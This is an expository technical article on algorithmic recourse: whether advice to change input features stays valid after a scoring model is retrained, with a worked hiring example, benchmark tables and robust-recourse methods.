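# Which recommended changes to a model's input features stay valid after the model is retrained

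## What a recommended change is and what can undo it

Algorithmic recourse is the practice of telling a person who has received an unfavourable decision from a predictive model what to change to get a favourable one. Banks use such models to decide on loans, employers to screen applicants, and hospitals to allocate treatment. The advice recommends changes to facts that the model uses, such as earning more, paying off a credit card or finishing a degree. The person may spend months or years making the change before applying again. By then the organisation may have replaced the model, and the new one may weigh those facts differently.

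A scoring model is a function fitted to past cases. It takes a list of measured facts about a person, called input features, and returns a number, such as the estimated probability that a borrower will repay. The organisation using the model sets a threshold and gives the favourable decision to everyone whose score reaches it. The score is used in place of the outcome, a fact that nobody can observe when the decision is made, such as whether the borrower will repay.

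Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave this advice its best-known form. A counterfactual explanation states what the person's features would have had to be for the model to return a different result. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone earning £30,000 and tells her that £45,000 would have secured it. Many profiles would have secured the loan, so the method looks for the one nearest to her own. Given her features x, it finds the accepted profile x′ that minimises c(x, x′), where c measures how far x′ is from x or how hard it is to reach.

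US credit law has long required something vaguer. According to *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019), a lender who turns someone down must state specific reasons, usually no more than four. The notice can list "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short, or by how much. A counterfactual explanation includes that amount.

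That figure holds for one model, though. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged this. They expected the advice to help where the model and its surroundings change little over time, or where the organisation keeps an "artificially frozen" copy of the model for that person. They also suggested that organisations could agree by contract to honour the advice for a set period. Such an agreement is needed because organisations retrain their models, which means fitting them again on the same or newer data and replacing the old versions. Barocas and colleagues note that lenders do this routinely with credit models, as the economy and borrowers' habits change. *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events* (2020) dismisses a halt to retraining as impractical and instead proposes adding to the next training set every profile the company has promised to accept, labelled with the promised result. These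 added cases are fictitious, as the paper concedes, so the next model partly fits outcomes that nobody has observed.

A recommended change is valid if the model in force at reassessment gives the promised prediction.

### From a profile to an action

A counterfactual explanation gives a person the feature values that would change a model's decision, but not the actions that would produce those values. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) shows why the actions matter. Suppose a bank lends when salary plus five times the account balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 scores $200,000. If only one of these changes, she needs a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people in her position save 30% of their salary, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to her balance, which brings her score to exactly $225,000.

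Links between features can also hurt her chances. Barocas and colleagues describe someone who is advised to earn more and does so by switching employers. The switch resets his length of employment, another feature in the model, and he can miss the threshold despite his higher income.

Working out which features change together requires a structural causal model, a set of equations that each give one variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term for everything unobserved. In the loan example, the balance equals 0.3 times the salary plus noise, and the noise for this applicant is $2,500. An intervention, usually written with the do-operator as in do(salary := 85,000), replaces one of the equations with a fixed value. This changes the variables downstream but not those upstream. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) likens an intervention to an idealised experiment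 in which a single factor changes and the effects travel along causal pathways.

Predicting what an action will do for a particular person means inferring her noise terms from her current features, replacing the equation for the feature she acts on, and recomputing everything else with the same noise. Textbooks call these three steps abduction, action and prediction.

The method depends on having the right equations, and data alone may not determine them. In *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026) construct two structural causal models that agree on every observation and on the average result of every experiment. Yet for the same applicant taking the same action, one model predicts acceptance and the other rejection.

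Features also differ in how they relate to the outcome. A cause feature influences the outcome, and an effect feature is one that the outcome influences. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) give the example of a company that screens applicants for a software engineering job. A master's degree teaches people to program, so it is a cause of skill. Frequent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, is an effect of skill. Both features help to predict skill, and a model fitted purely for accuracy uses both. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) point out that predicting a cause from its effects is very common in machine learning. For example, a program that reads handwriting infers the digit a person meant to write from the marks on the page.

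### Acceptance and improvement

We can judge a recommended change by whether the retrained model accepts the person who made it and by whether her real outcome improves. A change can meet one of these criteria and fail the other.

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) uses the example of a hospital that admits untested visitors only if a model rates them unlikely to have Covid, based partly on their symptoms. Taking cough drops changes the prediction but does not affect the infection, whereas vaccination lowers the actual risk. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) calls a response to the model improvement if it causes a positive change in the outcome, and gaming if it changes only the prediction. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives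 an example from lending, where applicants open dummy credit card accounts to raise their credit scores.

A person may also have improved and still be rejected, because the model uses only her features after the change. A forecast that also uses her earlier features can detect improvement that the model misses.

Methods for generating advice all search for the change that takes the least effort, but they differ in what that change must achieve. A counterfactual explanation requires only that the model accept the new profile. Causal recourse, which grew out of the work of Karimi and colleagues, requires that the model probably accept the person once the causal equations account for the effects of her action. Improvement-focused recourse requires that the real outcome probably be favourable after the action, whatever the model predicts.

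The distinction also reveals a weakness in honouring advice by contract. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup argue that if an organisation guarantees a change that brings no improvement, it has made "a binding commitment to misclassification". If it refuses the guarantee, people may put effort into a change that won't count under the next model. They add that gaming is not always wrong, since some models serve purposes that ought to be thwarted.

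### Four things that can change

Between the advice and the reassessment, four things can change, separately or together.

Retraining can change a model even when the data stay the same, because training often involves chance, for example in the starting values of a neural network. Many different models can fit the same data about equally well while disagreeing about individuals. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) gives the example of a hypothetical loan applicant who needs £5,000 more income under one model and £15,000 more under another that is just as accurate. In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Wang and colleagues (2021) generated counterfactual explanations from a base model, then trained 100 more models with a single training case removed and 100 with different random starting values, and checked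 how many of the explanations still worked. *Don't Explain Noise* (2022) reports that for ensembles trained with randomness, such as random forests, often fewer than half of naive explanations remain valid.

The mix of people can change. A lender that starts advertising to students will see younger applicants with shorter credit histories, even if people with a given history are as likely to repay as before. Statisticians call this covariate shift, which means that the distribution of the features changes but the probability of the outcome given the features does not. The ideal rule then stays the same. Schölkopf and colleagues warn that the fitted rule may still change, because a model fitted to limited data tends to be a simple function that does well where most cases lie, and most cases now lie elsewhere.

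The relation between features and outcome can change, so the same profile may have a different chance of success. In a recession, an income that used to be enough for a given debt may stop being enough. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) describes such shifts as prevalent in tabular data, the kind lenders and employers keep, because the tables leave out variables that matter. For effect features, the relation can also change when the outcome becomes more or less common. If an infection becomes more common, a cough is stronger evidence of it than before, even though the infection causes coughs as often as it did.

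People who follow the advice can change the data. Barocas and colleagues list this as a reason a lender might have to retrain, since borrowers may change their behaviour en masse in response to lenders' explanations. König and colleagues give the example of tools that automatically post daily contributions to GitHub. If enough applicants use them, GitHub activity becomes a weaker sign of skill, and a refitted model may stop rewarding it. Unlike a recession, this shift is caused by the organisation's own advice, so someone who knows the advice and the causal structure can in principle predict its direction.

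### A hiring example

A model with two features is small enough to check claims about recommended changes by hand. Suppose an employer wants to know how skilled applicants for a programming job are, and scores them on their training and online activity. All the variables are Gaussian, meaning they follow a bell curve, and N(m, v) denotes a Gaussian with mean m and variance v.

- Training score: X_C ~ N(0, 1)
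- Skill: Y = X_C + U_Y
- Online activity score: X_E = Y + U_E

The noise terms U_Y and U_E are independent, and each follows N(0, 1). Training is a cause feature and activity is an effect feature. An applicant is qualified if Y is at least 0. The equations and the hiring story both come from a paper by König and colleagues, which uses the equations for a different example, a psychiatric patient asking for a day outside the facility.

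The employer sees x_C and x_E and has to estimate Y. Given the training score, skill follows N(x_C, 1). Given a skill of y, the activity score follows N(y, 1). By Bayes' rule, the density of y given both scores is proportional to

exp(−(y − x_C)²/2) × exp(−(x_E − y)²/2).

Completing the square turns this into a constant times exp(−(y − (x_C + x_E)/2)²), a normal curve with mean (x_C + x_E)/2 and variance 1/2. So the best prediction of skill is the average of the two scores. The probability that the applicant is qualified is Φ((x_C + x_E)/√2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of N(0, 1). If the employer invites everyone who is at least 50% likely to be qualified, it accepts an applicant when x_C + x_E ≥ 0.

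The distribution of training scores cancels out of this calculation, so the best rule stays the same if next year's applicants have more training on average and nothing else differs. The rule would change if the spread of either noise term changed.

An applicant with a training score of −1 and an activity score of 0 has a predicted skill of −0.5 and about a 24% estimated chance of being qualified, so the employer turns her down. To be accepted, she needs the two scores to add up to zero.

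She can raise her activity score by 1, which is the intervention do(X_E := 1). Her training stays at −1 because activity doesn't affect it. Her profile becomes (−1, 1), with a predicted skill of 0.

She can instead raise her training score by half a point. This is enough because training affects skill and skill affects activity, so her activity score rises too. If the two scores moved independently, she would need a full point here too. From the three steps earlier, activity minus training equals U_Y + U_E, which is 1 for her. If she raises training to −0.5 and the noise stays at 1, activity becomes 0.5. Her profile is then (−0.5, 0.5), and the predicted skill is again 0.

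The calculation for training assumes that her noise terms stay the same, but they might change. Raising the activity score to 1 requires no assumption about U_Y or U_E, because she sets that score directly. Plečko and colleagues illustrate how noise terms can change with a student who fails an exam, goes to the teaching assistants' office hours and retakes the exam two weeks later. The student's ability is presumably much the same, but her sleep and stress levels may differ.

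## Recommendations built to survive a set of future models

The applicant in the hiring example can reach the cut-off by raising her activity score to 1, which gives her the profile (−1, 1) and a predicted skill of exactly 0. When the employer gives that advice, nobody knows whether its next model will accept the profile. Researchers handle this by describing the models that might come next and working out what share of them would accept her. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, define the validity of a changed profile x′ after a model change as

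R_Q(x′) = Pr[f accepts x′], with f drawn from Q.

Here Q is a probability distribution over the models that may replace the current one.

R depends heavily on Q. If the employer redeploys an identical model, R is 1 for the profile (−1, 1). If it refits the model on a fresh sample from the same population, each weight lands slightly above or below 0.5. Her score is then the activity weight minus the training weight, which is about as likely to be negative as positive, so R is about 1/2. If the employer keeps the same weights but raises the cut-off by any amount, R is 0. A claim that a method's recommendations are 95% valid after retraining therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which models were sampled and how. For example, the two batches of retrained models in the study by Black, Wang and colleagues were samples from two different Qs.

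### Measured failure rates

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, were the first to try to measure how often recommended changes fail after an organisation refits its model on shifted data. They trained a model on one dataset and generated a recommended change for each person it turned down. They then trained a second model of the same type, with the same settings, on a second dataset and counted the changed profiles that it rejected.

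The experiments used three pairs of datasets. The first holds bail decisions from 1978 and 1980, with more than 8,000 cases each. The second holds school results for 129 pupils in Jordan and 122 in Kuwait. The third is a German credit dataset of 900 applicants, before and after other researchers corrected errors in it, and represents a lender that finds mistakes in its own records. The table gives the percentage of recommended changes that failed when the recommendation was the nearest accepted profile, as in the method of Wachter and colleagues.

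| Type of model | Bail, 1978 to 1980 | Schools, Jordan to Kuwait | Credit, original to corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98.3 | 66.0 | 3.9 |
| Random forest | 0.7 | 76.5 | 36.8 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.5 | 57.1 | 23.7 |
| Linear support vector machine | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Small neural network | 91.4 | 50.0 | no advice found |
| Larger neural network | 0.1 | 30.3 | 0 |

Accuracy does not explain the pattern. The two logistic regressions on the bail data were 94% and 95.4% accurate, yet the later one rejected nearly every profile that the earlier one had accepted. The advice method doesn't explain it either. Rawal and colleagues also tried a method by Berk Ustun and colleagues that uses only feature values found in the data, and it failed 96.6% of the time with logistic regression on the bail data. With the support vector machine, which also has a straight boundary,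 Ustun's method failed 3% of the time on the bail data and every time on the credit data, while the nearest-profile method showed the reverse pattern. Recommendations computed from a causal model failed 96% of the time with a random forest on the credit data, but never with logistic regression.

Each of these figures comes from one pair of datasets, so they show that near-total failure can happen but not how often. The school figures are also based on very few pupils.

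To vary the shift in a controlled way, the same researchers simulated two independent features and labelled a case favourable when their sum was at least 0, the same rule as in the hiring example. They then changed one feature's weight in the labelling rule by up to 60% in either direction. In a separate test, they kept the rule and moved the average of both features. The failure rate generally rose with the size of the shift and reached 100% in some settings, but the recommendations stayed valid when the averages moved downwards. So the direction of a shift matters as well as its size, and covariate shift alone can invalidate recommendations.

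### Why the cheapest change tends to fail first

Methods that look for the least effort stop as soon as the current model accepts a person's new profile, so they leave people close to the boundary between acceptance and rejection. Rawal and colleagues prove a theorem about this by splitting the length of a recommended change into the distance from the person to the old boundary and the distance by which the new profile overshoots it. If two recommended changes for the same person have the same expected distance to the boundary, the one with the smaller expected length has the smaller expected overshoot. It also has the higher expected chance of failing, assuming that the boundary moves by a random amount that averages zero and that the new model is more likely to accept a profile further beyond the boundary.

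The result depends heavily on the assumption about q. In the hiring example, the activity route and the training route both bring the applicant exactly to the boundary. The activity route takes twice as much effort but is no safer, because all the extra effort goes into reaching the boundary. With the cut-off fixed at 0, any pair of new weights that rejects (−1, 1) also rejects (−0.5, 0.5). Effort makes a recommendation safer only when it moves the person past the boundary.

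Their formula for the size of the risk needs stronger assumptions. Both models are linear, and the new boundary is parallel to the old one but stricter by a distance δ. The search for advice moves straight towards the boundary and beyond it, and at every step has the same chance of stopping, however far it has already gone. For a continuous feature this gives the overshoot an exponential distribution with density ρ·exp(−ρl), whose average is 1/ρ. A recommended change fails if its overshoot is smaller than δ, so the probability of failure is

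∫ from 0 to δ of ρ·exp(−ρl) dl = 1 − exp(−ρδ).

About 10% of recommendations fail if the boundary moves by a tenth of the average overshoot, and 63% fail if it moves by the whole average overshoot. For features that change in whole-number steps, the corresponding formula for the share that fails is 1 − (1 − ρ)^δ. Rawal and colleagues extend both formulas to curved boundaries, where they give lower bounds.

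Real searches don't stop at a constant rate. Many aim to stop on the boundary, which corresponds to an infinite ρ, and then any tightening makes the advice fail. A parallel shift is also a special case, though it does occur. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) studies lenders and universities with a fixed number of places, where the cut-off rises once enough rejected applicants follow their advice, even though the scoring model hasn't changed.

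The formula also shows that leaving the overshoot to chance is wasteful. To keep failures to 5%, ρδ can be at most 0.051, so the average overshoot has to be almost twenty times δ, the distance the boundary moves, whereas nobody would fail if everyone overshot by exactly δ.

The same weakness appears even when the data don't change. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, consider an organisation that has several models with almost identical error rates and either switches between them or can't say which is best. Such models tend to disagree about unusual profiles, and the nearest accepted profile may be one that hardly any real person has. They therefore compare it with the nearest accepted profile in a region where real cases occur. Under a single fixed model, reaching the realistic profile takes a larger change, though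 less than twice as large with a perfect generative model of the data. In practice the generative model has to be estimated, and they expect a larger gap. In their experiments, the realistic profiles were more likely to stay accepted under another model.

Rawal and colleagues report that recommendations based on real data were sometimes more likely to stay valid after retraining and sometimes failed completely. This conflicts less with the finding of Pawelczyk and colleagues than it appears to, because the two groups classify methods differently. Rawal and colleagues count Ustun's method as realistic, while Pawelczyk and colleagues group it with methods that only minimise distance.

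### Planning for the worst model in a set

A robust recommendation deliberately asks for a larger change than the current model requires. The designer specifies a set of possible future models and looks for the smallest change that all or most of them would accept. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju, 2021) proposed the first method of this kind, called ROAR. Its set contains every model whose weights differ from the current ones by no more than a fixed amount. This assumes that an organisation that updates its model often makes only small changes each time.

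ROAR starts from the person's current profile and finds the weights within the bound that give it the highest loss, a penalty that grows as the model moves away from acceptance. It then shifts the profile a small step to reduce the sum of that loss and λ times the cost of the change, where λ is a number the designer sets. Different weights may now give the highest loss, so ROAR repeats both steps until the sum stops falling.

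The hiring example is simple enough to solve without the iterations. Suppose each weight may move by up to ε from 0.5 while the cut-off stays at 0, and the applicant raises her activity score to a. Her training score is −1, so the worst model for her puts the most weight on training and the least on activity. She needs

−(0.5 + ε) + a(0.5 − ε) ≥ 0, or a ≥ (0.5 + ε)/(0.5 − ε).

With ε = 0, the advice is unchanged and she needs an activity score of 1. She needs 1.5 with ε = 0.1 and 3 with ε = 0.25. The required score grows without limit as ε approaches 0.5, because the worst model at ε = 0.5 gives activity no weight. Her skill is the same in every case, since activity does not affect it.

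Unlike this strict requirement, ROAR's sum limits the extra cost of a robust recommendation. ROAR minimizes the sum, so the total for its recommendation is no higher than the total for the low-cost one. The extra cost therefore can't exceed the low-cost recommendation's worst-case loss divided by λ. Upadhyay and colleagues use this reasoning to prove a bound on the extra cost. The bound protects people from unreasonable demands, but it also means that ROAR may recommend a profile that some models in the set would reject.

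The tests of ROAR used two versions of the German credit data, 2,102 small-business loans made in California between 1989 and 2012, and data on 649 pupils at two Portuguese schools. Each test generated recommendations from a model fitted to one part of the data and checked them against a model fitted to the other. With logistic regression, 54% of nearest-profile recommendations stayed valid under the second model for credit, 31% for business loans and 29% for schools, compared with 94%, 98% and 67% for ROAR. The average total change across features was larger with ROAR than with the nearest-profile method on the credit data (3.13 against 1.02) and the school data (10.9 against 8.4). On the business loans, ROAR's average change was slightly smaller than the nearest-profile method's (3.14 against 3.57) but about twice that of Ustun's method (1.50), whose recommendations stayed valid only 16%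 of the time.

The results were weaker for neural networks. ROAR requires a linear model, so for a network it uses LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's behaviour near one person's data. On the credit data, only 78% of the resulting recommendations were valid for the current network, and 72% for the network trained on the corrected data.

The method does not determine how large the bound should be, but in the hiring example we can check what a given ε implies. If the weights on training and activity move by d_C and d_E, the average squared error of the skill prediction rises from 0.5 by (d_C + d_E)² + 2d_E². The model that raises the applicant's requirement to 1.5, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, has an error 4% above the minimum. The model that raises it to 3, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, has an error 25% above the minimum. An employer with plenty of data from an unchanged population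 would never end up with the second model. At ε = 0.25, her extra effort protects her against a change in how training, skill and activity relate to one another.

A designer can define the set by accuracy instead. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, look for the cheapest change that every model within a stated distance of the best fit would accept. For a linear model they approximate that set by an ellipsoid around the fitted weights θ, and the worst score in it has an exact formula:

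θ·x′ − √(2ε · x′ᵀH⁻¹x′).

Here ε is the tolerated increase in training loss, and the matrix H measures how quickly the loss rises as the weights move in each direction. The second term is the safety margin, which is large for profiles whose scores depend on weights that the data determine poorly. In the hiring example, the applicant needs an activity score of about 1.27 to satisfy every model whose squared error is within 1% of the minimum, and about 2.07 if the tolerance is 10%. Turbal and colleagues prove that a larger tolerance always requires a larger change.

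For neural networks, their method lets only the last layer vary. On a dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO, its recommendations survived every retrained network in the test, at an average distance of 3.53. A rival method had a survival rate of 83% at a distance of 3.12. The researchers had tuned all the methods for robustness, so users who don't know what kind of change is coming should expect somewhat lower survival rates.

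### Certificates, stability tests and ensembles

Later methods differ mainly in how they represent the future models. An interval certificate replaces each weight with a range and computes the range of possible scores. For the hiring applicant at (−1, 1.5), with both weights between 0.4 and 0.6, training contributes between −0.6 and −0.4 and activity between 0.6 and 0.9. The total lies between 0 and 0.5, so every model in the range accepts her. RNCE issues certificates of this kind for neural networks. Another method, APΔS, draws random weight changes within a bound and checks whether each resulting model accepts the profile. If all 1,378 draws accept it, there is 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of the models within the bound do. If fewer than 99.5% did, the chance that all 1,378 draws would accept it is below 0.1%.

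A local-stability test uses only the current model. RobX, the best-known example, makes small random changes to the recommended profile and calculates the model's average acceptance probability across the changed versions, minus the standard deviation. The profile passes if the result is above a threshold. If it fails, RobX moves it towards a nearby favourable case from the training data that passes. A profile surrounded by confident acceptances should lie well away from the decision boundary, and so will probably still be accepted after retraining.

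Ensemble methods actually train the alternative models. BetaRCE fits 32 networks to bootstrap samples, which are drawn with replacement from the original dataset and match its size. It then searches for a nearby profile that, with 95% confidence, at least 90% of such models would accept. Of these approaches, this one comes closest to estimating R_Q directly. Its result applies to the kinds of retraining the user chose to simulate.

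### One test for eight kinds of change

The published scores for these methods can't be compared because each study used its own set of changed models. Kostrzewa and Zięba put six robust methods and two ordinary ones through the same test. They used four datasets: breast cancer diagnoses, diabetes diagnoses, wine quality, and HELOC, a set of home-equity credit applications. For each dataset they trained five neural networks, and for each network they made 25 altered versions for each of eight kinds of change, giving 1,000 changed models per dataset. Each method produced one recommendation per person from the original network, and none of the changed models were used to generate or tune the recommendations.

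| Kind of change | How the researchers made it | Predictions altered |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | resample the training data | 4.92% |
| Architecture | change the network's width or depth | 4.69% |
| New initialisation | same data, new random starting values | 4.57% |
| Label update | flip 1%, 5% or 10% of training labels | 3.69% |
| Training settings | change the optimiser or its settings | 3.10% |
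| Data addition | add cases held in reserve | 2.18% |
| Data deletion | remove 1%, 5% or 10% of cases | 1.87% |
| Bounded weight change | nudge every weight within a small limit | 0.95% |

The last column gives the share of test cases for which the changed model's decision differed from the original's. Bounded weight changes, the kind the formal certificates cover, alter the fewest decisions. Ordinary retraining on a resampled dataset alters about five times as many.

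On the breast cancer data, 94% of APΔS's recommendations remained valid after bounded weight changes, but only 16% did after a change of architecture and 11% after a new initialisation. These results are consistent with its certificate, which covers only random weight changes within the chosen limit.

The researchers had estimated that limit at about 0.0075 by briefly continuing the original network's training on new cases. When they instead estimated it from networks trained independently on bootstrap samples, it came to between 0.62 and 0.71, and APΔS found no acceptable recommendation for any of the people they tried. Two networks can make nearly the same predictions with very different weights, so a limit on the weights is a poor guide to how far a freshly trained network's decisions will differ.

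The ordinary nearest-profile method's results also varied with the kind of change, from 96% under bounded weight changes to 50% under a new initialisation on the breast cancer data. For every dataset and each of the eight kinds of change, BetaRCE stayed above 91%, RNCE at or above 95%, and RobX at or above 99.4%. RNCE's certificate covers only weight changes of at most 0.005, so it does not guarantee the result observed under retraining.

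The next table shows two of the four datasets. "Valid" is the percentage of all requests that produced a recommendation that both the original network and a changed one accepted, averaged over the eight kinds of change. Distance is the average change per feature, in units of that feature's typical spread.

| Method | Breast cancer: valid | Breast cancer: distance | HELOC: valid | HELOC: distance |
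|---|---|---|---|---|
| APΔS | 53.1 | 0.69 | 93.8 | 0.36 |
| Nearest profile (Wachter) | 67.8 | 1.16 | 52.0 | 0.44 |
| ROAR | 94.6 | 1.23 | 86.2 | 0.48 |
| Nearest favourable training case | 94.8 | 1.55 | 83.1 | 0.86 |
| BetaRCE | 97.0 | 1.86 | 97.7 | 0.92 |
| RNCE | 98.5 | 1.57 | 99.2 | 0.95 |
| RobX, ordinary threshold | 99.9 | 1.92 | 100 | 0.96 |
| RobX, strict threshold | 100 | 2.62 | 100 | 1.37 |

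Recommendations with higher validity generally require bigger changes to the input features. On the HELOC data, RobX roughly doubles the distance between the original and recommended inputs compared with the nearest-profile method, and raises validity from 52% to 100%. The strict version of RobX increases the distance by another 40% with no measurable benefit.

The extra distance needed to gain validity varies widely, though. APΔS gave the shortest changes on every dataset, and on HELOC it beat the nearest-profile method on both distance and validity. Its estimated limit there was about six times as large as on the breast cancer data, which may explain part of the difference. Extra distance also doesn't always improve validity. The nearest favourable training case is about as far away as the robust recommendations, but it was 12 to 18 percentage points less likely to stay valid on three of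 the four datasets. This limits the advice of Pawelczyk and colleagues to prefer realistic profiles, because a real case can still be close to the decision boundary.

The share of valid recommendations that survive model changes can mislead on its own. On the wine data, 93% of ROAR's valid recommendations survived, but only 73% of all its recommendations were valid for the original network. As a result, only 68% worked both before and after the changes.

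All the changed models in this test were trained on data from the same population as the originals, apart from random errors added to some labels. The test therefore covers retraining and redesign, but not a recession or a steady trend, which can eventually change the model by more than any fixed margin allows. The researchers also left out features that people cannot change and the time it takes to act on advice.

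### Two more methods from 2026

The benchmark does not include two other methods that appeared in the same year. Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, work with a posterior, a probability distribution over a network's weights given the data seen so far. Their method, PSCE, looks for profiles to which the network gives a high acceptance probability on average, with little variation across the weights. They prove that after an update

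new acceptance probability ≥ old acceptance probability − 2√(K/2),

where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution over weights has moved from the old one. By this bound, a profile that starts at 95% is certain to stay above 50% as long as K is no more than about 0.101.

The proof applies to any profile, whichever method found it, but nobody can calculate K when giving the advice, because the new data do not yet exist. Duell and Fan also tested only very small updates. They trained a network on 95% of a breast cancer dataset, then added 1% of the data at a time and adjusted only the last layer, in very small steps. K never exceeded 0.0005, about 1/200 of the limit, and the acceptance probability stayed above 99%. They acknowledge that the bound is useful only when updates are small. Full retraining from new starting values would probably put K far outside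 that range.

Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026) propose a method called CROCE in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*. They train an ensemble of 40 models on bootstrap samples and record the average acceptance probability these models give each training case. They then fit a generative model that learns which profiles are common at each level of agreement. The user sets the minimum level of agreement, γ, and can change it later without retraining anything.

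For neural networks on the HELOC data, raising γ from 0.7 to 0.9 increased the share of retrained models that accepted the recommended profiles from 92.9% to 97.7%. The total recommended change, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1, grew from 2.2 to 3.2. Most of the gain in robustness came at moderate settings. The test models were trained on new bootstrap samples of the same data, and Kostrzewa and colleagues warn that the method may fail if the real change is of a kind the ensemble doesn't include.

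In the same test RobX reached only 78.6%, although it scored 100% on HELOC in the eight-way benchmark. For CROCE's comparison, the researchers set RobX's threshold to the lowest value at which the current model accepted every recommendation, while the benchmark used the typical stability of favourable training cases. The two tests also used different procedures to produce the retrained models.

### Acceptance without improvement

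A safety margin is designed to secure acceptance and may not change the real outcome at all. When the hiring applicant raises only her activity score, her chance of being qualified stays at 24%, but the employer's model estimates it at 64% for a score of 1.5 and 92% for a score of 3. A larger margin on an effect feature therefore makes the model's mistake larger and harder for a later model to correct. Margins on the training route require smaller changes and do some good. For the same two values of ε, she would need to raise her training by 0.6 or 0.75 instead of 0.5, and her skill would rise by the same amount.

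An organisation could instead promise to honour its old advice, as Wachter and colleagues suggested. Upadhyay and colleagues considered and rejected this before they designed ROAR, because a bank might have to lend to people whom its new model rates as poor risks. They also considered retraining under a constraint that keeps all the old advice valid, but that requires access to the training process and could leave the bank with a model that fits its current customers badly. Kostrzewa and colleagues point out that an organisation similarly can't use the earlier proposal to add promised profiles to the training data when someone else manages the model.

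The bank's losses are a weaker argument for margins than they may seem. If the recommended change does not improve the outcome, a margin that keeps the recommendation valid after retraining also leads the bank to lend to poor risks, without anyone deciding to accept the loss. In the hiring example, the employer that promises to accept an activity score of 1 and the employer that asks for 3 both hire someone with a 24% chance of being qualified, but the applicant does three times as much work to reach 3.

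A margin requires a larger change from everyone who follows the advice, including people whom the new model would have accepted anyway. With a promise, the organisation loses only when its new model would correctly reject someone who followed the old advice. A promise also covers every kind of model change, including the trends and recessions that the designer of a margin left out of the set. The organisation's losses from a promise grow with the time it allows people to act, and with the share of them whose real outcome has not improved.

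## Relations between features and outcome that hold across environments

A safety margin keeps a recommended change valid for models close to the current one, but requires more effort from the person. Another approach is to find relations between features and outcome that stay the same when circumstances change. If a model uses only those relations, retraining produces the same rule, so a change that satisfied the old model also satisfies the new one without a margin.

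Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical method called invariant causal prediction. It needs data from at least two environments, such as different years, regions or experiments. Within each environment, all cases must follow one distribution. A set of features is invariant if the outcome, given those features, has the same distribution in every environment.

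According to Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, the economist Trygve Haavelmo realised in 1943 that the relation between an outcome and its direct causes still holds when other parts of the system are disturbed. Peters and colleagues reversed this reasoning and used invariance to find the causes.

### Testing every subset

The method tests every subset of the features, including the empty one. In the faster of its two versions, a single regression on all the data predicts the outcome from each subset. A subset fails if the prediction errors in one environment have a different average or spread from those in the others. The method returns the features that appear in every subset that passes.

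Write S* for the set of direct causes, Ŝ for the set that the method returns, and α for the error rate of each test, such as 5%. The guarantee is

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee holds because S* is invariant and therefore passes its test with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever it passes, it is one of the sets in the intersection, so the intersection contains only features in S*. Errors in the tests of other subsets can make the result smaller or larger, but they can't add a feature that isn't a cause. This is why the method needs no correction for running thousands of tests, which Li and Goeman (2026), in *On the error control of invariant causal prediction*, call somewhat unexpected.

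The hiring example has two features and so four subsets of features. Suppose the employer starts recruiting at universities, and the average training score rises from 0 to m while nothing else changes (the training shift). Suppose that in another year online activity becomes a noisier sign of skill, perhaps because many programmers move their work to private sites, and the variance of U_E rises from 1 to 3 (the noise shift). The table gives the best prediction of skill from each subset, with the error variance in brackets.

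| Features used | Original data | After the training shift | After the noise shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (2) | m (2) | 0 (2) |
| Training | x_C (1) | x_C (1) | x_C (1) |
| Activity | 2x_E/3 (2/3) | (2x_E + m)/3 (2/3) | 2x_E/5 (6/5) |
| Both | (x_C + x_E)/2 (1/2) | (x_C + x_E)/2 (1/2) | (3x_C + x_E)/4 (3/4) |

The bottom right entry comes from the same calculation as the original rule. When skill is y, activity now follows N(y, 3), so the density of y is proportional to exp(−(y − x_C)²/2 − (x_E − y)²/6). Completing the square gives a normal distribution with mean (3x_C + x_E)/4 and variance 3/4.

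If the employer compares the original data with the data after the training shift, {C} and {C, E} pass, while {E} and the empty set fail. The two passing sets share only training, so the method correctly returns {C}. If it compares the original data with the data after the noise shift, {C} passes, and so does the empty set, because the distribution of skill hasn't changed. They have no features in common, so the method returns no features. With all three datasets, only {C} passes.

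After the noise shift, the retrained model rejects the applicant whichever recommendation she followed. If she raised her activity, her profile is (−1, 1), which scores −0.5. If she raised her training, her profile is (−0.5, 0.5), which scores −0.25. The new weights are those of the worst model in the earlier margin calculation with ε = 0.25, so she again needs an activity score of 3 or a training score of −0.25.

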